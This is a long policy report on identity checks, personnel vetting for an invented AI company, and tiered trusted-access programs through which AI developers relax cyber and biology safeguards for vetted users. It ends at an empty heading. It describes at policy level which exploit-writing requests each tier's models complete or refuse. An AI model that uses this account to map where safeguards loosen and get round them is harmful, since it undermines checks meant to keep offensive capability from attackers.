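False matches are also more likely when the impostor is demographically similar to the person being impersonated. Biometric Update reports that in the DHS rally, the median system wrongly matched such people 11 times as often. The vendor Shufti counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 1 in 5,000, although its overall rate was below 1 in 10,000. Developers should ask vendors for the rate among similar people, because tests on random pairs make a system look safer than it is.

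### What the errors mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access, 1 percent of them are impostors, and the process accepts 2 percent of impostors and refuses 3 percent of genuine applicants. That refusal rate is lower than any of the five complete systems achieved. The process would admit 20 of the 1,000 impostors and refuse 2,970 of the 99,000 genuine applicants.

About 1 in 4,800 of the people admitted is an impostor, compared with 1 in 100 applicants. The process rejects 3,950 people, three-quarters of whom are genuine. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and a developer should not ban someone because of it.

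Many providers let people try again. If applicants get three tries and each is independent, an impostor gets in with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent, and a genuine applicant fails all three with probability 0.03³, or 0.0027 percent. The number of impostors admitted rises to 59, and the number of genuine applicants refused falls to about 3.

A genuine applicant's repeated attempts are probably not independent, because the cause of the first failure often remains. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine liveness products with 634 volunteers. One product refused 66 percent of genuine users who took a picture with an iPhone in dim light. It refused 4 percent of those who used a Samsung phone in the same light, and nobody under office lighting. Someone who makes three attempts with the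 same phone in the same dark room is therefore likely to fail all of them.

Suppose that 990 of the genuine applicants have a problem that makes them fail every time, and that the rest fail each try independently about 2 percent of the time. On the first try, 2,970 people are still refused, but about 991 are now refused after three tries.

| Tries allowed | Impostors admitted | Genuine people refused |
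|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 2,970 |
| Three, all independent | 59 | 3 |
| Three, with 990 genuine people who always fail | 59 | 991 |

The figure of 59 is also uncertain. It would be lower if the same flaw exposed an impostor each time, and higher if impostors improved with practice. A developer should limit the number of tries and count them across accounts, so that an applicant can't get three more by using a new email address.

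Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and advises people to retake the photo in better light or use another ID. This is good advice because it addresses the likely cause of the failure. People who still fail can ask Anthropic to review their case. OpenAI is less flexible and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions to its identity check.

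Temoshok and colleagues recommend *trusted referees* for people whom the standard process cannot handle. Referees are trained staff who can weigh other evidence, such as proof of a recent name change. Reviewing all 3,950 first-try refusals at ten minutes each would take about 660 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a large developer, and it would keep many genuine people from losing access because of a bad camera or an old photograph.

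### The privacy cost of keeping identity data

In the example, the developer collects documents and face images from 99,000 genuine people to stop 980 impostors. Each stored set creates a risk for its owner, who can replace a stolen passport but not a face or a date of birth. In October 2025 Discord said that attackers who breached a customer-service contractor may have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

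Biometric Update reports that users of Claude objected to giving their identity data to Persona. Anthropic responds to such concerns by not copying the images to its own systems or training models on them, and by restricting what its verification partners may do with them. A thief who broke into Anthropic's storage would therefore not find the images there. But the arrangement also concentrates the documents of many companies' customers at one firm, and Anthropic's staff can still open the records, for instance to review an appeal.

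How long a company keeps the images probably matters more than where it keeps them. A company that verifies the identities of 100,000 people a year and deletes their images after one day holds about 270 sets at any time. Keeping them for 30 days to handle appeals raises that to about 8,200, and keeping them for three years raises it to 300,000. Fast deletion is feasible, since Fatima and colleagues required all five vendors in their study to delete data within 24 hours. Anthropic's help page says that Anthropic decides how long to keep the data, but refers readers to the privacy policy for details.

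The developer can keep a record of the check without keeping the images. Temoshok and colleagues require the account record to show what type of document the person used, who issued it, how the checker validated it and which level the person reached. This is usually enough for an auditor to confirm that the check took place. IAL3 is an exception because it requires a stored biometric, which is one more reason to reserve it for a few powerful positions.

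Bans are harder to reconcile with privacy, because recognizing a banned person who returns under another name requires a developer to keep some data about that person, such as a document number or a face. The NIST guidelines permit developers to search for each new face in a stored collection if no more than 1 search in 1,000 produces a false match. At that rate, the system could wrongly link 100 of every 100,000 applicants to someone else, and the guidelines forbid refusing any of them until a human has reviewed the match. A developer could reduce the intrusion by storing this data only for people it has banned.

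Reusable digital credentials could avoid much of this collection. A government or another trusted issuer checks a person's identity once and puts a signed credential in a digital wallet on her phone. She can then prove a single fact, such as her nationality if an export rule requires it, without sending an image of her passport. NIST added user-controlled wallets to its 2025 guidelines, and Temoshok and colleagues accept suitable digital credentials as evidence at IAL2.

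A credential that reveals less can also make misuse harder to trace. If the developer learns only that a real person holds the account, it cannot check her name against a sanctions list or give it to investigators. As a compromise, the issuer could give the developer a lasting pseudonym, which is enough to enforce a ban, and disclose the name only in response to a valid legal demand. The pseudonym may be enough for lower-risk access, though a developer will probably still want the name for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic currently refuses digital IDs, which rules out this option for its users.

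## Vetting employees and contractors

Dana wants a tier 3 job restarting Northmere's servers. Her passport is genuine and the photo matches her, so the company knows who she is. It still has to decide whether to trust her with a job whose holder could leak a complete training method.

US agencies have vetted their own staff for decades, and AI companies have begun to hire people with that experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. A company can copy much of the government's procedure, but it can't search intelligence files, and employment law limits what it may ask.

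### Checks before access

Northmere could add checks as the tiers rise:

| Tier | People | Checks before access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | Right to work, government lists, criminal record, past employment |
| 2 | 220 | Tier 1 checks, plus a short form on outside jobs and business interests |
| 3 | 60 | Tier 1 checks, plus a full questionnaire and a review of foreign contacts |
| 4 and 5 | 20 | Tier 3 checks, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know her |

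Every US employer must confirm that a new hire may legally work in the country. Northmere also checks Dana's name against the government's sanctions and export-control lists, using her date of birth to rule out people who share her name. It then searches court records and contacts her former employers, using phone numbers it finds itself rather than those on her résumé. Someone with a forged passport may struggle to produce a former manager who remembers working with her. Constantin reports that Anthropic has told investors that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so.

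The full questionnaire follows the "Private SF-86" that Thiergart and colleagues propose in the *SL5 Standard*. People complete the original SF-86 for a US security clearance. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests, and a deliberate lie on it is a federal crime. If Dana lied to Northmere, she would usually lose only the job. The company checks her answers against the sources a private employer may lawfully use, which leaves many answers unconfirmed. The form is still useful because the company can act more easily on a lie it later discovers than on a fact it never asked about.

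Thiergart and colleagues want staff at every level to fill in this form, but Just Security says most employees need only an immigration status check and a search of the lists. The draft standard is meant to stop the most capable states, so its stricter rule makes sense for a company that faces them. For a company near SL3, asking 900 office workers about their debts and relatives seems excessive. RAND does want a background check on everyone at SL3, so tier 1 includes criminal and employment checks.

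Suppose Dana's brother works for a state-owned bank abroad. In the foreign-contact review, Northmere asks how often they speak, whether either depends on the other for money, and whether anyone has used him to ask about her work. The reviewer wants to know whether somebody could pressure her through him and whether she would report it, and does not count the relationship itself against her.

Thiergart and colleagues reserve interviews for the two highest levels. If Northmere held four interviews for each of the 20 people in tiers 4 and 5, it would hold 80 interviews in total. Applicants naturally name friends as references, so the interviewer should ask each reference to suggest somebody else who knows the applicant.

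Vetting can take weeks, and managers will want new staff to start sooner. The draft standard allows provisional access if the company adds other controls in the meantime. For example, a new employee could begin on test servers that hold no unreleased models.

Northmere's 200 contractors work for other companies, which do their own hiring. Thiergart and colleagues assign sensitivity levels to outside developers' staff as well, and pass security requirements to subcontractors through contracts. Northmere should also approve each contractor by name. Otherwise a supplier could replace a vetted worker with an unvetted one without breaching its contract.

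### Judging what the checks find

The government's criteria for clearances are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, which took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover topics such as foreign influence, debts, drug use and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that lessen it. The *adjudicator*, who makes the decision, then considers the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was and how likely it is to happen again.

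Suppose Dana owes $30,000 for her mother's medical treatment and missed several payments last year. SEAD-4 treats unpaid debts as a concern, partly because people in financial trouble may be tempted to sell secrets. It gives the concern less weight if the cause was beyond the person's control and she acted responsibly. Dana disclosed the debt and has kept to a repayment plan for eight months. The adjudicator clears her and writes down why. An applicant who hid the same debt would probably do worse.

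Just Security recommends adapting SEAD-4 for the most sensitive roles, and highlights foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A company should not copy the whole directive. Its guidelines on sexual behavior and psychological conditions could lead a private employer to discriminate unlawfully. SEAD-4 also requires doubts to be resolved against the applicant, and many honest people would lose their jobs if a company applied that rule to every weak warning sign.

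Written criteria help adjudicators reach the same decision on the same facts, and they give a rejected applicant something specific to dispute. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires trained staff who treat people fairly and do not discriminate unlawfully. Northmere should also have someone other than Dana's future manager make the decision, because the manager wants the vacancy filled.

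### Checking people again after they join

Thiergart and colleagues rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behavior sets off an alert. If Northmere used these intervals for its own tiers, it would rescreen 600 people a year in tier 1 and between 200 and 277 in the other four tiers. About 70 percent of those rescreened would be in tier 1, where people can leak only ordinary business records. Northmere could rescreen tier 1 less often and spend the time saved on the 80 people in tiers 3 to 5.

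The US government has moved toward *continuous vetting*, in which software regularly checks criminal, financial and other records and alerts an investigator when something changes. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the Defense Department agency that handles most clearances, ended periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractor staff in April 2026. These staff now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. A private company has access to fewer records, so it has reason to ask its staff for updates more often.

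Rescreening alone is slow. If an employee becomes disloyal at a random time, the average wait for the next check is nine months on an 18-month cycle and six and a half months on a 13-month cycle. An automated alert about an arrest could arrive much sooner, but an employee who secretly agrees to work for a foreign government leaves no court record. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine rescreening with monitoring, which ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of custodians' work. They also have security, legal and personnel staff share information, so that the same investigator can learn of both a coworker's complaint and an odd download.

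### Whether vetting predicts betrayal

Nobody has shown that background checks can reliably pick out future traitors, and a proper test would be very hard to run. If 1 employee in 600 eventually betrayed their employer, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people to observe 50 betrayals. The employer would also have to hire people who failed the checks, because otherwise researchers couldn't learn whether those people would have betrayed it.

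Researchers usually start with insiders who were caught and look back for warning signs. In a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. Investigators can use these signs to decide where to look, but an employer can't infer from the number of resentful offenders how many resentful people will offend, and nearly all of them never will.

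The best-known analysis of this problem concerns lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It assumed an accuracy slightly above the median in the studies it had reviewed, and it expected real screening to do worse. An examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to spare most innocent people:

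| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only 1 in 200 people who fail is a spy. The second produces far fewer false alarms but misses 8 of the 10 spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare.

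Suppose 2 of Northmere's 1,200 staff and contractors intend harm, and its vetting detects 80 percent of such people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and the 5 percent is optimistic, since the council's first setting wrongly failed 16 percent.

- Guilty people flagged: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 on average.
- Innocent people flagged: 1,198 × 0.05 = about 60.
- Chance that a flagged person is guilty: 1.6 ÷ 61.5 = 2.6 percent, or about 1 in 38.

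A flag raises the chance that an employee is guilty from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 38. But if Northmere dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 37 innocent people for each guilty one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1 in 750 before a flagged person was more likely to be guilty than innocent. Repeated screening adds to the problem, because four rounds over six years would flag 19 percent of innocent staff at least once if the errors were independent.

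### What to do with a flag

Northmere should treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence. Running a second test on the flagged group, with the same error rates but errors independent of the first, would leave about 1.3 guilty people and 3 innocent ones, which would justify a serious investigation. But real checks often overlap. If both tests flag people for having relatives abroad, the same innocent people will fail twice and the second result will add almost no information.

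How the company treats the employee during the inquiry should depend on her job. Northmere could suspend a custodian's power to copy weights for a few days without changing her pay or other duties, since it could never recall a stolen copy. A tier 1 employee could keep all her access. In both cases, an investigator should ask the employee for an explanation unless doing so would help a thief destroy evidence. The company should also set a date by which it will clear her or explain what remains unresolved.

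Someone also has to read the underlying record. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official says the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and bring them to a human. That could save a great deal of time, but it would be dangerous if the human saw only a score, or had so many cases that agreeing with the software was the easy choice.

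Northmere can also reduce false alarms by running intrusive checks on fewer people. At a 5 percent error rate, screening the 80 people in tiers 3 to 5 would wrongly flag about 4. A malicious employee in tier 1 would escape these checks but could do far less damage.

A clean vetting result can also be wrong. If vetting detects 80 percent of malicious people and two are screened, the chance that at least one gets through is 36 percent. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying for Moscow. Northmere therefore still needs a second person to approve each copy of the weights, however well it vets its custodians.

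Evidence on continuous vetting is also weak. DCSA's guidance shows that the government trusts the method enough to give up periodic reinvestigations, but it doesn't measure how well the method works. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023, after the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting. The Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had not fully reported it. Automated checks of court and credit records could hardly have caught this, but colleagues who knew where to report it and expected a fair inquiry might have.

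### Foreign nationals and export rules

Vetting foreign employees raises the hardest questions about fairness. A foreign government can appeal to a researcher's loyalty, offer her a laboratory in her home country or threaten her parents. According to Constantin, Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. Just Security notes that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the industry objected.

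The US would lose a great deal from such a ban. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. In another count, 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China runs programs to recruit such researchers, and one whom an American company turned away could take her knowledge to a competitor there.

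Nationality is also a poor test of intent. Suppose that 400 of Northmere's 1,200 people are foreign nationals and that each is four times as likely as a citizen to intend harm, a ratio chosen only to favor the case for exclusion. On average, about 1.3 of the 2 malicious people would then be foreign nationals. If Northmere excluded all 400, it would lose about 300 people for each malicious person removed, and the remaining risk would come from citizens such as Ana Montes, the American who spied for Cuba. Screening people on their contacts and conduct would exclude fewer of them and would also apply to citizens.

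Under US export law, an employee's nationality can affect whether a company needs a license to show them controlled technology or source code. The Export Administration Regulations treat showing such material to a foreign person inside the US as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons under this rule, so a company that restricts every noncitizen goes further than the rule requires and may break the law against discrimination in hiring.

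Companies in other industries manage this through a *technology control plan*, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

At an aircraft manufacturer, controlled designs sit in files, and a log shows who opened them. An AI company needs to change one part of this usual plan, because an internal AI model could produce controlled information in answer to a question even if no file contains it. Just Security recommends logging what employees ask these models and what the models return. Most staff would never need or generate anything controlled.

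Some jobs will still require a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

A second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covers defense technology and is stricter, with a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. A company cannot always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under these rules. Just Security suggests excluding the affected employees from work meant to draw weapons information from a model, such as certain biological or nuclear evaluations, rather than from model access generally.

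ITAR also has a useful test for vetting. Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access in certain transfers, and an organization can screen employees for *substantive contacts* with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of passing technology on. The section was written for foreign organizations that already have US approval to receive defense items, so Northmere could use the screening questions but could not rely on the exemption. Northmere should also judge the answers in context, because nearly every immigrant has continuing contact with people from home, and screening on contact alone would flag thousands of honest researchers.

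### Disclosure rules and government help

Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) gives applicants rights over background reports. If Northmere pays an outside firm to investigate Dana's character and background, Northmere must tell her in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report.

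Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. According to Just Security, he argued that an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. This is a reasonable objection, because a real agent could learn from the report what investigators had missed. But most people flagged in vetting are innocent, and if the firm has confused Dana with another woman of the same name, she may be the only person who can notice the mistake.

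Northmere could reduce the conflict by having its own staff conduct the interviews, since these would probably not count as a third-party report. ICRAA also does not require advance disclosure when an employer seeks a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. This exception helps with an employee already under investigation but seldom with an applicant.

Government help with vetting could expand. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, orders defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. It gave them until October 3 to develop these partnerships, which "may include" help with personnel vetting but don't have to.

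Two months after the deadline, there is no clear public evidence that any agency has begun to vet AI companies' staff under the memorandum. In November, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs its own vetting. An unannounced arrangement may exist, since agencies seldom publicize such work. Companies cannot simply obtain security clearances for their employees instead. RAND explains that a US agency must sponsor each applicant, and that the applicant must need classified information for official duties.

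Just Security proposes that agencies keep the sensitive information and send companies only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources, but neither Northmere nor Dana could check the recommendation for mistakes. If agencies do this, a reviewer with access to the file should hear appeals. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined roles.

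### Two cases

In March 2024, the Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. According to the department, Google hired him in 2019, and he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In June 2022, a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China.

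Nothing in the public account suggests that a check in 2019 would have caught Ding. A foreign-contact review would have found ties to China that thousands of honest engineers also have. Later checks could have found the job offer, the travel and the new company. The copying lasted about a year. If Google had rescreened employees every 18 months, the chance of a check during that year would have been about two in three, and the check would have come, on average, halfway through. It would have found the outside work only if Ding admitted to it or Google looked for it in Chinese sources. Rescreening might have limited the theft but probably would not have prevented it.

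In the second case, the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recorder is awaiting trial. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal. A judge first held him as a flight risk, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as January 20.

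Prosecutors have not charged the former OpenAI engineer with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defense says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of either. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for assuming the investigation was complete. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* (2026) attributes the doubts about spying to the judge, but CNBC's more detailed account attributes them to the defense's motion.

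An employment check on the Saudi engineer suspected of spying on OpenAI would probably have been reassuring, since his LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). A review of his foreign contacts might have found more. Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on an AI project in his home country (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). He joined OpenAI in July 2025, so some of the alleged contact may have come before he was hired.

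Even if OpenAI had known about the messages, they would have been weak evidence. Talented engineers often receive job offers from their home countries, and such an offer doesn't show that anyone asked him to spy. He also worked on a product team, and under the SL5 draft he would have had to report foreign contacts only if his position ranked at the third level or above. If he had reported the offer, OpenAI could have discussed it with him and perhaps monitored his access more closely, but the report would not have justified dismissing him. The more specific warning signs in the complaint, such as his searches for meeting rooms, came after he was hired.

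## Admitting outside users to restricted capabilities

Northmere can interview Dana, call her former managers and watch how she works. It can't do any of this with a stranger abroad who wants its model to write an *exploit* (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). He may be testing his employer's network or planning to steal from someone else's, and his request could read the same either way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Refusing all such requests would hinder defenders and granting them all would help attackers, so trusted access programs try to tell the two apart by vetting the person asking.

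### How OpenAI's program grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity got fewer refusals, while teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask for an invitation. Verified users still could not use a model to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often.

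*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) gives an example of how the tiers differed. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration exploit for a flaw that was already public. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the local server.

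OpenAI reorganized the program in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models in the company's own test completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Access | Who can apply now | Typical work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
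| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and patching code | 1.5 percent |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins | 2.0 percent |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on a client's or employer's systems | 95.0 percent |

Blue barely changes the result because it relaxes only the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model in the first two rows, and the model itself still declines requests. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to decline less. The test did not cover the defensive work Blue is meant for, so Blue may still help a great deal there. For safety, mistakenly approving someone for Red matters far more than mistakenly approving them for Blue.

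The tier a user needs also depends on the model. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, for which OpenAI requires Red.

### An individual's application

Mateo, a hypothetical freelance researcher, looks for flaws in companies' software and reports them for rewards. He can apply only for Blue. He must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program.

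OpenAI makes him secure his account before it checks his identity. He registers two ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key. When he enrolls the key, it sends signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm the key is a suitable type. A passkey on his phone can serve as the second method but cannot replace the physical key. OpenAI then turns off his password, codes sent by email or text, and ordinary email recovery.

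Next, the applicant completes the identity check and chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak. OpenAI reviews the application and may reject it. If OpenAI approves him, he has to switch Daybreak on before using it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The setting is off by default, so he can do ordinary programming under ordinary safeguards.

Mateo can lose his approval without misusing anything. If he removes his only qualifying key or turns off the stronger account security, OpenAI may revoke his access. He would then have to fix the account, verify his identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. If he cannot sign in at all, he can use a saved recovery key to get back in after a 48-hour wait, which support staff cannot shorten.

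OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after finding and correcting a technical problem in its verification process that had affected them. It apologized and asked those users to verify themselves again and reapply under the current rules, but did not promise approval. OpenAI does not say on its help page how many accounts were affected or whether the problem had let unqualified people in.

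Withdrawing the approvals was defensible if OpenAI could no longer tell which were sound. But users who may have been in the middle of urgent work lost access because of OpenAI's error. For a tier as limited as Blue, the company could have set a deadline for reverification and suspended only accounts that missed it or looked suspicious. Immediate suspension would be justified for Red, because its users can do much more harm in a week.

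### An organization's application

Calder Water, an invented utility, has a security team of eight. Any employee can start its application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. One approval covers both the API and the company's ChatGPT and Codex workspace. Red requires a separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, requires another in addition.

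After approval, nothing changes until Calder turns the access on. For the programming interface, it goes through these steps:

1. An owner of the company's OpenAI organization opens a named project, since the default project is not eligible.
2. The owner enables the approved tier for that project, which can take 15 minutes to have effect.
3. The security team uses a key that belongs to the project.
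4. Its software names the Daybreak tier in each request. On some newer models, a request that omits this gets standard safeguards.

An engineer who only owns the project cannot enable the tier. In the ChatGPT and Codex workspace, an administrator can leave Daybreak off for everyone and turn it on for one role. Calder's customer-service chatbot runs in another project, so it keeps its ordinary safeguards. OpenAI also forbids Calder from using Daybreak for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen project key would not work from any other address.

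These steps control where the capability goes inside Calder, but Calder chooses the people, and OpenAI may have reviewed only the organization. The steps alone don't stop Calder from assigning the role to all 400 employees.

Even after approving a user, OpenAI can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model itself may refuse. Users who think a clearly defensive request was blocked by mistake can send the error and a short description of the task to OpenAI Support.

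### How Anthropic and Google choose

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations that it chose itself, made up of launch partners and over 40 others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. Anthropic selected these by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

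This test favors the maker of a widely used operating system over a hospital that runs it. That makes sense when few users can be admitted, because one repair by the maker protects every hospital that installs it. But admitting the maker does not help with flaws in the hospital's own setup, such as an old server left open to the internet.

Anthropic takes applications for a separate scheme, which *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as having three tiers. The tiers have included Mythos models since October. Google's Fairwind Program, which Flynn announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), admits only organizations.

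| Program | Who can apply | What the applicant must show | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Proof of professional testing, background checks and other controls | Up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access still blocks | Up to 25 people |
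| Google, Fairwind | Governments and trusted partners | A clean security history and a record of ethical work | Internal security teams |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. The government's involvement brings in knowledge of threats that a company lacks, but it could make foreign operators of power grids or banks reluctant to apply. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires partners to track which employees use the model and forbids them from sharing or selling access.

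The caps limit how many people a single approval can cover. Anthropic counts every administrator of an organization's Console account toward the cap, because administrators can give themselves access. A company with 20 administrators therefore has 55 places left for its testers under Red Team Access. If the company exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Organizations in the top two tiers may add only members of the team named in the application.

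### What to ask, and of whom

Identity is the easiest thing to check, and software can do most of the checking. Requiring only proof of identity admits students, volunteers and people between jobs, and lets the developer identify and ban people who misuse the model. It is a reasonable basis for a tier like Blue, where the model still refuses nearly all the advanced requests. But criminals can also pass an identity check, so access to working exploits calls for evidence that the applicant needs them for legitimate work.

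To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, an established testing firm needs only one piece of proof, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from client work. An in-house team must document its employer's security program and confirm that someone with authority approves each test.

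A CVE credit is probably the weakest of these proofs, because someone with little skill may now be able to earn one with an AI model's help. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. A client reference is better evidence of intent, especially if the reviewer calls the client.

Developers have good reasons to admit only institutions to the most dangerous tiers. An institution can supply managed computers, supervise its staff and sign a contract that it has the assets to honor. The advantage of admitting an individual is that the developer knows exactly whom it approved. Excluding individuals also shuts out the freelance researchers and volunteers who maintain and test much of the software that institutions depend on. Both OpenAI and Anthropic compromise by admitting individuals only to the lower tier.

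Invitations suit a very small program. A developer with room for 50 partners can choose those whose work protects the most people, without reviewing thousands of applications. But it will tend to pick organizations it already knows, while open applications let an unfamiliar water company make its case. Google's approach falls between the two, because applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, which is easy for existing customers and awkward for everyone else.

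A single check becomes outdated when people change jobs. If 20 percent of approved testers leave their employers each year, 36 percent of the approvals will describe the wrong job after two years (1 − 0.8²). OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, and OpenAI keeps checking that individuals still have a qualifying key and plan, but neither company's program pages set an expiry date for every approval. A key shows that a user controls their account but doesn't show whether they still do security work. Requiring users to renew their proof of profession each year would catch most changes without repeating the whole identity check. For individuals in the lowest tier, a notice asking them to confirm their details may be enough.

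### Access to biology capabilities

Developers are stricter with biology because a software update can't fix a person's vulnerability to a virus. Approving the wrong user could therefore do irreversible harm.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers access only to organizations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the organization's mission. The organization must also have channels for reporting misconduct, review its staff's access periodically and name someone to watch for insider threats. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

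These conditions rely on laboratories already supervising dangerous work. They suit a university or a drug company better than a new firm of three biologists, which may have a sound project but no one to spare as an insider-threat lead.

A more capable model, GPT-Rosalind, is available to approved organizations with business contracts. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate route, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. University laboratories elsewhere would have to qualify through the general program. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

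Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so it is not yet usable for professional biology. The company promises trusted access for biologists. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, describes an existing Life Sciences Verification Program that admits researchers by invitation. Biologists who join Anthropic's cyber program still face the biology safeguards, because membership changes only the cyber safeguards.

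### Broad access or a short list

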